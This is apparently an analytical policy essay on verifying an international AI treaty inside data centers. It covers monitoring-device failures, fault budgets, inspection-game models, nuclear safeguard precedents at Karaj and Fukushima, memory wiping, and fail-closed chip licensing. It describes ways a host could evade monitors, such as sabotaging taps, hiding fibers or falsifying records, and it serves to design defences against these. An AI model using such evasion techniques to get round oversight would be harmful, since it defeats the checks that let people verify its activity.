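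Laboratory examination gives the host limited reassurance, because examiners may find a suspicious circuit but cannot certify that a complex chip has none. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A verifier might also break its own device to get its technicians into the building or, if the design is fail-closed, to cause an outage.

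### Fault budgets and investigations

The agreed limit that Cankaya suggests for deliberate faults could also cover failures that the host might have caused. In the hypothetical facility, a limit of 103 failures a year would allow about 15 more than occur in an average year, and either side could try to use that margin.

Each type of equipment would need its own failure budget. A hundred broken power meters might be tolerable, but the computers that check the host's data would need a much smaller budget, since even a tiny leak there is serious. Recorders on boundary links might also need a budget near zero, because a host needs little time to send out a model.

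The agreement would then have to specify what happens when a budget runs out. Cankaya asks for escalating steps of disclosure and investigation that end reliably in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the content of the investigation open. For the hypothetical facility, the steps might be:

1. After an isolated failure within the budget, technicians replace the device, and both sides seal the old one and put it in storage.
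2. If two devices fail in one pod on the same day, or a group of devices exceeds its budget, the host has to produce the temperature, power and entry records for that period.
3. If the records do not explain the failures, or the annual total passes 103, both sides examine the stored devices. The verifier also checks more of the host's data from the hours before and after each gap.
4. If the evidence points to a deliberate act, or either side refuses a step, the governments take over.

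The early steps should start automatically. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws lessons for AI from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. It notes that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. It therefore proposes that anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections without any state having to make an accusation. The case for automatic triggers is at least as strong in an agreement between great powers, because the suspect would itself be powerful. The proposal leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

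In the same data, the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. An agreement between the United States and China that followed this pattern would leave each country to investigate its own suspicions about the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Some investigations will fail to find a cause under any procedure. The parties could count each unexplained failure as, say, three failures against the budget. A host with several unexplained failures would then face closer checks sooner, without the verifier having to claim proof of sabotage. Like Cankaya's rule on missing data, this would be harsh on an unlucky host.

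### How many false alarms to accept

Game theorists have studied such choices since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which an inspector can err by sounding an alarm at an honest site or by missing a violation. A factory that tests light bulbs can make the same two kinds of error, but no one is trying to deceive it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude quality control and random accidents from the field for that reason. Broken monitoring devices are hard to classify because most failures would be accidents, but a few might be part of a strategy.

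Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when a state prefers to obey an arms control agreement. The calculation adds two quantities to *p*, *C* and *G* from the deterrence rule: α, the chance of a false alarm, and *F*, what a false alarm costs an honest host. If the inspector carries out the check, the host does better by complying when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G* + α × *F*

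The last term is there because an honest host also suffers from false alarms, which makes honesty less attractive. Suppose *C* is 40 and *G* is 10. Without false alarms, *p* has to exceed 20%. With α at 5% and *F* at 5, the requirement rises only to 20.5%. But if the verifier treated every alarm as a proven violation, *F* would be as high as *C*. If α were also 50%, meaning a false alarm in half of all honest years, *p* would have to exceed 60%. The verifier can use a sensitive alarm without punishing honest hosts if investigations are routine and put little burden on the host.

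Counting failures meets that standard only if enough alarms lead to findings that both sides accept. The 5% threshold would raise an alarm for 48% of hosts that added 15 failures, well above the required 20.5%, but an alarm only starts an investigation. If one investigation in five reached a finding that both sides accepted, *p* would fall to about 10%, and cheating would be worthwhile. The 20% threshold would raise an alarm for 78% of these hosts, but *p* would still be only about 16%.

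When the inspector can choose whether to check at all, the model's solution is a mixed strategy in which the host sometimes cheats. If the host always complied, checks would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop checking, and the host could then cheat safely. For example, a check might have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the host complies and a 50% chance of detecting a violation when it cheats. If a false alarm harms the inspector a tenth as much as detecting a violation helps it, the host cheats about 1% of the time.

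Avenhaus shows that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to always check and to accept a stated number of false alarms. If that number is high enough and the host believes the commitment, the host complies. A published fault budget with automatic investigations would be such a commitment, though the host would also learn from it exactly how many failures it could add before triggering an investigation.

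Some assumptions of these models suit data centers poorly. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, assume that inspectors clear up every false alarm, after which the game continues. They conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when scheduling inspections. This is reasonable if inspectors can measure a container of nuclear material again, but they can't go back and record traffic that a broken tap missed. In a model of inspections over time, Avenhaus also assumes that a thorough check at the end of the year finds any violation. A chip count might show that accelerators were stolen, but copying a model may leave no evidence at the facility.

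The models also count false alarms as a loss for the inspector. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* describes avoiding them as clearly in both players' interest. A rival state acting as inspector might welcome a false alarm if it embarrassed the host or gave the rival's technicians access to the building.

In the arms control models, the inspector sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the test, but in a data center the host influences that rate by how well it maintains the equipment. If the host neglected the devices for several years, accidental failures would increase, and the verifier would have to either investigate constantly or raise the budget.

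## Restoring confidence after a monitoring gap

A verifier can know why a device failed without knowing what the facility did while the device was down. Even if both sides agree that a tap wore out, the verifier has to decide how much of its earlier knowledge of the facility it can still trust. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades and call the result of a serious gap a loss of continuity of knowledge.

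*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* (Bean, Blair and Pickett, 2014) defines continuity of knowledge as the outcome of having data about an item or activity that is "uninterrupted and authentic" and sufficient for the IAEA to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors usually attain this knowledge by measuring the material. They then maintain it with seals, cameras and repeated checks, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.

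Inspectors' confidence is highest right after a measurement and declines with time, since a seal may have broken or someone may have moved the material. Each check raises their confidence again, and an equipment failure lowers it abruptly. Below some level, they can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to take a new one.

When several methods monitor the same thing, Bean and colleagues suggest a weighted average:

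*C* = (*w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

where each *C* on the right is the confidence that one method provides and each *w* is that method's weight. Suppose a pod has a tap, a power meter and a camera with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and each provides 90% confidence. If the tap fails, the overall figure falls from 90% to 45%. Existing IAEA practice is stricter. When inspectors rely on two surveillance methods together and either one fails, they lose the whole result.

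The average works best when all the methods would detect the same violation. In the example, only the tap could reveal that someone had used a permitted model to write propaganda. After the tap fails, confidence on that point is close to zero, even though the average is 45%. A verifier would need a separate confidence figure for each kind of violation. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula leaves out failures that affect several methods at once.

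One proposed rule, borrowed from signal processing, is to check at least twice in the time a violation would take. If a state needed twelve months to divert and enrich reactor fuel, a check every six months would be enough. By the same rule, a verifier would need to check the hypothetical facility every three and a half hours to catch a site-wide training run before it reached the level the draft treaty bans. To catch someone copying a one-terabyte model over a fast link, it would need to check every 40 seconds.

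After a monitoring gap, nuclear inspectors can often restore confidence by checking the material itself. If a store held 500 fuel assemblies before the cameras failed and inspectors later find the same 500 intact, they know that none are missing. A past computation, however, may leave nothing to check. Once new data has overwritten its memory, an accelerator that trained a forbidden model overnight looks the same as one that sat idle.

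Some information that nuclear inspectors need is just as hard to recover. Once a country has buried spent fuel in a repository and filled in the tunnels, nobody can measure it again. Inspectors must then rely on monitoring the entrance and listening for undeclared digging. They have a similar problem when they monitor an activity instead of a stock of material, as they did at an Iranian workshop in 2021.

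### Four cameras at Karaj

The workshop, in Karaj near Tehran, made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there to check that Iran was not diverting parts. If inspectors had not seen how many parts the workshop made, they could not find out later by counting the ones Iran showed them. In this respect, the workshop was more like a data center than a fuel store, where inspectors can recount the fuel after a gap.

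In February 2021, Iran suspended the IAEA's access to the site but let the cameras keep filming. It promised to hand over the recordings if its 2015 nuclear agreement with world powers came back into force. In June, an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop. Iran then removed all four cameras.

Inspectors saw the cameras on September 4, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). One was in pieces, another was severely damaged, and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over the activities the cameras had recorded.

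On September 12, Iran agreed to let inspectors service "the identified equipment" at its nuclear sites and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under seals from both sides. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that inspectors serviced equipment at every necessary location except the workshop at Karaj, where Iran refused to let them in on September 26. They could not install new cameras there or confirm that the workshop had not resumed production. Grossi called the refusal contrary to the agreement.

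Iran gave several reasons for keeping the cameras out. Its envoy said Karaj was still under "security and judicial investigations", which was why the agreement referred to "identified equipment" (RNZ, 2021). The head of Iran's nuclear program said the cameras were unnecessary because other countries had broken the 2015 deal, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. In October, Iran wrote that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. Grossi rejected that idea and offered to let Iran examine the cameras with IAEA officials present, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

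In mid-December, six months after the attack, Iran agreed to let the IAEA reinstall cameras, but the new footage would also stay sealed in Iran. The agreement did not settle what had happened to the missing recording. Grossi found its disappearance "very strange", according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*. In Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*, an unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device too.

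In January 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would make the parts in Esfahan instead of Karaj, Sawt Beirut International reported. This soon left the new cameras at Karaj with little to film. The IAEA installed cameras in Esfahan too, but Iran's envoy said that the agency would not receive their memory cards until Iran resumed carrying out the 2015 deal. Without the recordings, the IAEA could not confirm whether production in Esfahan had begun, according to the International Crisis Group.

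A third party's attack may have caused the loss of the cameras in June, as Iran says, but Iran's own decisions kept the IAEA out for months afterward. An AI agreement that excused gaps caused by outsiders would therefore need a separate deadline for installing replacements, whatever had caused the damage. A host might reasonably need several days to examine a bombed hall, and the verifier could film the exits in the meantime. The agreement should also list the equipment and sites it covers, because the parties could easily dispute what a phrase like "identified equipment" includes.

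A second copy of the recordings, stored outside the building, would have preserved the evidence from before the attack, which commitments alone could not have done.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

The monitoring gap at Karaj affected one workshop, but since June 2025 the IAEA has lost track of most of Iran's enriched uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* (2026). Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites under a September 2025 agreement, but stopped carrying it out when UN sanctions returned, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

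A second war began in February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran signed an interim deal, Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*. By mid-November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. They had visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

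An IAEA report of November 13, 2026 said inspectors could not verify 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. They also did not know where 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted material. After more than a year without access, it could not show that Iran had diverted any either.

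Grossi has proposed restoring access in small technical steps. Iran now wants a broader political agreement first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), and its deputy foreign minister said that inspections of the damaged sites were probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. A host whose data center had been attacked could raise the same objection to foreign technicians. The objection would have some merit, because technicians checking which taps survived would also learn what the attack had destroyed.

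The IAEA has no baseline for one Iranian enrichment plant. Iran told the agency about the new plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. An inspection was planned for the next day, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that nobody from the agency has seen the plant and that its exact location remains unconfirmed. In a data center, the verifier would need to count the chips and record the cabling before the first workload ran, or it would have nothing to compare with after a gap.

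### Fukushima Daiichi

The IAEA has recovered much more after an accident in a country that wanted its help. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which held 14,633 fuel assemblies in six reactors and two storage facilities. The IAEA's cameras lost power, and radiation kept its inspectors out. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency restored part of its knowledge. The authors work for the IAEA, the Japanese regulator and the plant's operator, so they have reason to present their cooperation favorably, but they also say what remained unverified.

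The IAEA already had a procedure for what it calls an anomaly, an unusual condition that limits its ability to reach conclusions about a facility. It opened an anomaly for each facility on the site and drew up a plan for the ways someone might divert fuel. Until inspectors could return, the agency used satellite images and public information, and carried out extra inspections elsewhere in Japan. The first team entered in October 2011, seven months after the accident. It installed new cameras in the least damaged buildings but could not yet check the fuel in their pools.

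| Fuel | Share of assemblies | Progress by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Two lightly damaged reactors and both storage facilities | About 70% | All checked within four years of the accident |
| Storage pools of the four damaged reactors | About 20% | About half checked, in two campaigns that ended in 2014 and 2021 |
| Melted cores of three reactors | About 10% | None checked |

Inspectors needed new methods to verify some of the recovered fuel. Rubble hid the faint blue glow they normally use to recognize spent fuel, so they used a radiation detector instead. Deposits covered the serial numbers of some unused fuel, so the IAEA adapted another detector to confirm that this fuel contained uranium-235.

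Where inspectors could not reach the fuel, the IAEA monitored for attempts to remove it. It put cameras and radiation detectors on a hillside facing the damaged reactors to detect anyone lifting an unshielded assembly from the pools. As the operator built new routes for removing fuel, the IAEA installed cameras along them. Japan also invited the agency to make regular short-notice visits to agreed places on the site.

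This took years even with a cooperative host, partly because the parties had to invent the methods as they went. The IAEA finished drafting general guidelines for safeguards after nuclear accidents only in 2024, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An AI agreement could set out substitute measures before the first monitoring gap occurs.

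Guarding the exits would work for accelerators, which are heavy and have to leave through a door, but it would work less well for data. Someone could send a stolen model out through an optical fiber that inspectors don't know about, and it would not give off radiation detectable from a distance, as spent fuel does.

### Checking a data center afterwards

Counting the accelerators is the closest equivalent to measuring the fuel again. If only the camera over one pod failed, inspectors could check all 300 chips in the pod. After a site-wide gap, they could check a random sample. If 100 of the 100,000 accelerators were missing, checking about 3,000 randomly chosen positions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty place or dummy. Inspectors would have to make each chip they check compute something, because a serial number doesn't show that a server is real, just as it doesn't show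 that a fuel casing is full.

They would also inspect the cables and monitoring devices. Cankaya wants inspectors to check random samples of the optical parts that control the flow of data, and to confirm who made each device. After a camera failure, they should check every part the camera covered. This could reveal a hidden fiber that was still in place, but probably not one the host had removed before the inspectors arrived. A complete count would not show what the chips did during the gap or whether data left.

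The host's own records are more detailed but harder to trust, because no commitments exist for traffic that a broken tap missed. The verifier could require the host to hash its copy of that traffic and hand over the hashes as soon as the gap ended. That would stop the host from changing the records later, but the host could have falsified them before hashing.

Commitments from other taps provide a partial check. If the boundary recorder kept working while a pod's tap was down, the verifier can demand the data behind the recorder's commitments and look for anything that came from that pod. If the boundary recorder failed, the pods' taps may show whether a large file left the accelerators, but they would miss a model that the host had moved to other storage earlier. The telecommunications company at the far end of the link may also have traffic logs, but they would help little if the company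 colluded with the host, as Cankaya assumes.

Sensors that stayed on can narrow down what happened during the gap. A pod of 300 accelerators that each draw one kilowatt uses 7,200 kilowatt-hours in a day at full load. If its meter recorded 720, the pod did a tenth of a day's work at most, and if it recorded zero, the pod did none. A reading near 7,200 fits the declared work and a forbidden training run equally well. The meter also cannot show whether data left, because sending a model takes very little electricity.

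Sensors may also give conflicting evidence. Bean and colleagues ask what inspectors should conclude if a seal looks broken but the camera in the same area shows no undeclared activity, and leave the question to future analysis.

The verifier can connect the records with the sensor readings by re-running the declared work. This works best for training, because a training run periodically saves its state in a file called a checkpoint. If the host committed to one checkpoint before the gap and another after it, the verifier's computers can start from the first, repeat the declared training steps and check whether they arrive at the second. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives the inputs to a faster, untrusted one but withholds the claimed result, so the faster machine cannot fake a match by copying it.

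Repeating all the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier would repeat a random sample of steps and estimate the total. A pod of 300 accelerators has 7,200 accelerator-hours available in a day. If the declared training needed 6,800 and the meter showed the pod at full load, 400 accelerator-hours would be unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, that is enough for about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 6% of the draft treaty's monitoring limit.

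A match proves that the declared steps lead to the second checkpoint, but not that this pod carried them out during the gap, because the host could have done the work earlier or elsewhere and left the pod free for something else. A mismatch could again mean either cheating or a technical fault. For example, different chips can round numbers differently, so the parties would need software that makes the results identical on all of them.

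Re-running is a much weaker check for a model that serves users. The requests and answers passed through the broken tap, so the host could invent a day of innocent conversations and run them through the permitted model afterwards, and the re-run would match. No re-run can reveal whether the host also sent data out of the building.

### Wiping the memory

The verifier can also stop the host from keeping what it made during a gap. Computers can falsely report that they have deleted a file, so Cankaya proposes filling the memory with other data until there is no room for the file:

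1. Technicians disconnect the pod from other machines, so that it cannot borrow their memory.
2. The verifier supplies random data, which no program can compress, until it has filled all the memory and drives.
3. The verifier picks positions at random and demands their contents within a short deadline.
4. If the answers are correct and on time, the host reconnects the pod and reloads its software through a working tap.

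The deadline can replace unplugging the cables if the timing is precise enough. Reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the same data from another server takes at least one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell the two apart under these conditions, so unplugging the cables is safer for now.

Cankaya's 2026 draft estimates that wiping a whole pod's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, would take tens of minutes. Wiping the drives inside the servers would take hours because they write more slowly. Engineers have only begun to test the method, but the estimate for volatile memory looks plausible. If each of 300 accelerators had 80 gigabytes, a single 400-gigabit-per-second link could fill all 24 terabytes in eight minutes, and filling the servers' main memory would take additional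 time.

The lost computing time would be affordable. A unit of 256 accelerators that earns $100,000 a day would lose about $2,100 in half an hour and $17,000 in four hours. Doing this after all 88 accidental failures in a year would cost the hypothetical facility between $180,000 and $1.5 million, not counting the time to reload everything.

Random challenges detect large hidden files well. If the host kept a one-terabyte model in those 24 terabytes, it would have no room for about 4% of the random data. The chance that 110 challenges all missed the absent part would be

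(23/24)¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.9%

The challenges would almost never find a 256-bit encryption key because it takes up so little space. Drives also contain spare capacity that ordinary commands cannot reach, and Cankaya lists this space as an open problem. To save time, the pod could generate the filler itself from a short formula, but a dishonest host might then recalculate the requested pieces instead of storing them. The deadline would have to be too short for the host to do this.

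The wipe may also destroy evidence of what ran during the gap, so the host should first commit to the memory's contents and keep a copy inside the facility for the verifier's checks. When the host reloads its own work afterwards, a forbidden model could return among the files. The strictest rule would let the host reload only files it had committed to before the gap. An honest host would then lose any progress made since its last committed checkpoint, which gives it a reason to save and commit often.

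A successful wipe shows that no large file from the gap survives in the machines that the verifier filled. If the host first copied a model to another pod, the verifier would have to wipe that pod too, and perhaps every drive the original pod could reach. The verifier can't wipe a copy in a building it doesn't know about. After an unrecorded gap on a boundary link, it might have to assume that any model in the facility at the time also exists elsewhere, and look for signs that someone is using it there.

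## Whether a facility should stop when its monitoring stops

After a monitoring gap, the verifier can recount the chips and wipe the memory, but it can't recover a model that has already been sent out of the facility. Preventing that requires closing the link as soon as its recorder fails. The case for fail-closed design is strongest for this kind of violation. It is harder to decide how many other devices should stop something when they break.

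### The case for stopping

Some violations finish before anyone can respond. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 80 seconds, and no technician could replace a recorder that fast. Only an automatic response within seconds would help against copying. Quick repairs do help against hidden training, which takes hours or months.

Some violations, such as copying a model or using a permitted one to write propaganda, also leave no trace. If a violation reliably left evidence, the verifier could let the facility keep running while monitoring was down and investigate later. Without evidence, the chance of detection is close to zero, so even a severe penalty would do little to deter violations.

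The host's incentives are another reason to choose a fail-closed design. In a fail-open design, the host loses nothing when a monitoring device fails, so it has little reason to fix an overheating cabinet. If the failure also stopped a pod of 300 accelerators, the host would lose about $117,000 a day at the earnings Cankaya estimates, enough to justify substantial spending on maintenance. A host that broke a tap on purpose would also stop the machines it wanted to use unobserved, so the verifier would have less need to tell sabotage from accident.

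Misuse of a boundary link can be fast and leave no evidence, which is a good reason to close the link when its recorder fails. This reasoning applies poorly to stopping a pod when the camera over its racks fails, because removing accelerators takes longer and a later count would reveal it.

Fail-closed design can also create bad incentives. A host that loses money whenever a monitor fails has a reason to make the monitor appear to work, and so does an honest night-shift manager under pressure from a customer. The verifier also has less reason to supply reliable equipment. It would lose evidence if its equipment broke in a fail-open facility, but when the facility shuts down instead, the host bears most of the cost, and the verifier could save money by using cheap components. An agreement could make the verifier pay for outages above an agreed rate, but the two sides would then argue over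 who had caused each outage.

### What stopping would cost

The most obvious objection is the cost. Suppose the whole hypothetical facility stops whenever any of its 1,000 devices is broken, and stays off until the repair is finished. The average number of broken devices at any moment is

1,000 devices × 24 hours ÷ 100,000 hours = 0.24

If failures are independent, the chance that every device is working is *e*^(−0.24), or about 79%. The facility is therefore stopped for

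1 − *e*^(−0.24) ≈ 21%

of the time, or about 78 days a year. Adding up the 88 repairs would give 24%, but some of them overlap.

Faster repairs or a smaller stop would reduce the loss. The last column uses Cankaya's estimate of earnings, which comes to about $39 million a day for 100,000 accelerators.

| What stops | Repair time | Calculation | Capacity lost | Earnings lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
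| Whole site | 24 hours | 1 − *e*^(−0.24) | 21% | $3 billion |
| Whole site | 1 hour | 1 − *e*^(−0.01) | 1% | $140 million |
| Only the part that the dead device covers | 24 hours | 24 ÷ 100,000 | 0.024% | $3.4 million |

Cankaya's upper limit for the cost of monitoring is 10% of the cost of the hardware, and the preferred limit is 1%. Stopping the whole site for every repair would cost twice the upper limit if each repair took 24 hours. If each took one hour, the outages alone would use up the preferred limit. Repairs that fast would also require spare devices that both sides had already inspected, and technicians from both sides on call day and night.

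Stopping only the affected part of a facility answers the cost objection well. The 0.024% loss figure assumes that each device covers its own 100 accelerators. If a pod of 300 had a tap, a power meter and a camera, and stopped when any of them failed, the loss would triple to about 0.07%, which is still small.

Stopping pods when their monitoring stops does little to help the verifier prevent hidden training, because accidental gaps would hide little computing. It helps more where a gap would let the host misuse a permitted model.

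Wiping a pod's memory after a monitoring gap loses at most about a sixth as much computing time as stopping the pod for a day, not counting the time to reload its software. A fail-open design followed by a wipe is therefore the better choice for violations that a wipe can undo.

A large training run weakens the reply about cost, because its pods depend on each other. If a run spans *k* devices and halts when any of them stops its part, it is halted for

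1 − *e*^(−*k* × 24 ÷ 100,000)

of the time. A run across 100 devices, or 10,000 accelerators, would lose 2.4%. A run across all 1,000 devices would lose 21%, as if the whole site had stopped.

The host could avoid most of this by keeping spare pods and moving the work to one of them. Large runs already need a way to continue after a fault. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run, 100,000 accelerators would have about two interruptions an hour, while the monitors would add one every four days. The extra interruptions would hardly matter if the run could resume within minutes, but waiting a day for each repair would delay it severely.

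### Sabotage through the monitor

A device that can stop a facility also gives the verifier a way to sabotage it. Anyone who compromises the device, such as a criminal group or a third country that wants the treaty to fail, gets the same power. The damage could be much greater than the 0.024% above, because the devices would probably share a design. One software flaw could disable all 1,000 of them and stop the whole facility.

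The chip industry has made a similar objection to kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it.

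Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the statement in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. The summons shows that China, a likely party to an AI treaty, already suspects foreign hardware in its data centers.

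Nvidia objected mainly to hidden controls that someone could use without the owner's knowledge or consent. A treaty device would be visible, and the host would have agreed to it. But a fail-closed monitor is easier to abuse than a kill switch, because an attacker can cause a shutdown just by breaking the monitor, without learning how to send a valid command.

Designers could limit the verifier's power by giving the device no channel for incoming commands, so that only a local fault could trigger a stop. The verifier might still have hidden a trigger in the chip before delivery, and laboratory tests can't rule that out.

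Because the device is in the host's building, the host could also wire around it in an emergency and restart the facility, though doing so would openly break the agreement. Sabotage by the verifier would then disrupt the facility for hours rather than weeks. A disruption that short would be of little use to the verifier in peacetime, but it would be useful at the start of a military crisis.

Fear of retaliation might restrain both sides, because each would host the other's devices. This works best between countries with similar amounts of computing, because otherwise the country with more data centers would have more to lose.

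### Chip-security bills in Congress

US lawmakers have debated a milder form of control over exported chips in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to keep advanced AI chips from being smuggled into China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the mechanisms the bill requires could themselves be new weaknesses. The version of the bill it discusses would also have had officials assess further controls, including ones that slow or disable a chip.

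A later version, which Michigan congressman Huizenga offered in June, moved away from such controls. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), if a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, the Commerce Department may require a report after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The chip keeps working in the meantime, so the design is fail-open with a duty to report.

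The same text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes that clause and concludes that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause says only that the bill does not direct officials to require them.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. That week, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips.

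In March, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

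The legislation offers little support for a fail-closed treaty. Huizenga's text does not require a shutdown even for chips sent abroad, and it does not apply to chips in the United States. A treaty could ask Congress to accept a device that might let China stop American data centers, and that would be much harder to pass than Huizenga's text.

### Chips that need a renewed license

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. As Infobae describes it, companies would need licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. If such licenses expired, the chip itself would be fail-closed. A design could work like this:

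1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and a public key, with which the chip can check the license issuer's signature but can't forge it.
2. The issuer signs a license for that chip, good for a fixed amount of work, such as six hours at full speed.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. Counting work is safer than checking the date, because a host could set a clock back.
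4. Before the count reaches zero, the chip needs a new license with a higher serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Without it, the chip stops.

Under a treaty, the issuer could renew a pod's licenses only while the pod's monitors kept producing a complete record. If a monitor failed, the pod would keep running until its current licenses expired. In the hypothetical facility, six-hour licenses would limit a site-wide monitoring gap to about 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs. Day-long licenses would allow about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

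Licenses would not stop copying, because someone could send a stored model out of the building even while every accelerator was disabled pending renewal. A boundary link therefore needs its own way to fail closed, such as a gateway without a bypass or a bypass tap in reverse mode.

Licenses would also make sabotage easier and harder to undo. The issuer could stop chips by no longer replying to renewal requests, without sending a command or breaking anything. If one office issued licenses for a whole country, an outage at that office that lasted longer than a license would stop every licensed chip. The host could wire around an external device but could not easily remove a check inside the chip. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep unmonitored pods running by renewing their licenses.

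Some proposals put the controls beside the chip instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a secure processor that could save copies of an AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

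To prevent tampering, the secure processor could have an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if someone opens it. This is an extreme fail-closed design, because nobody can repair the chip afterward. If each of 100,000 enclosures raised a false alarm once in a million hours, they would destroy about 876 chips a year, worth about $27 million at 2025 prices. If a false alarm only stopped the chip until both sides had inspected it, the loss would be far smaller, but a thief would have more time to attack the enclosure.

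### Nuclear plants and slaughterhouses

Nuclear safeguards lean toward keeping the facility running. *INFCIRC/153*, the model for the IAEA's agreements with most countries, calls for safeguards that avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of facilities. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff to carry out an operation, so they have to ask the operator when they need something done.

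Shutting down a reactor whenever a camera failed would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the rules prohibit only "undue" interference, so a treaty might define a short stop of one pod as acceptable.

The nuclear rule also works best when inspectors can measure the material again after a gap. At the Karaj workshop, production continued without cameras, and inspectors were left permanently uncertain because they couldn't recover the evidence. The precedent therefore supports fail-open design more for cameras that watch racks of accelerators than for recorders on boundary links.

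American meat inspection follows the opposite rule, since federal law forbids slaughter without inspectors present. Food Safety News' *It was business as usual on first business day of partial government shutdown* (2018) reported that a beef plant in Colorado with about 5,000 workers would have had to close without them. One reason for such a strict rule is that inspectors examine the animals before slaughter as well as after, and the first examination cannot be done later. Similarly, nobody can go back and examine what a broken tap missed.

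The rule works because the government almost always provides the inspectors. USDA's *FSIS 2024 Contingency Plan* keeps meat inspection going during a government shutdown. CSPI's *Will food safety workers be fired or lose pay during government shutdown* explains that without inspection, the live animals would have nowhere to go.

When budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home in 2013, the American Meat Institute, an industry group, wrote to President Obama that the government had a legal duty to provide them (PerishableNews, *AMI: Federal Government Required By Law To Provide Meat & Poultry Inspection*, 2013). Under a fail-closed treaty, the verifier would need a similar legal duty to supply working devices, spare parts and technicians on time.

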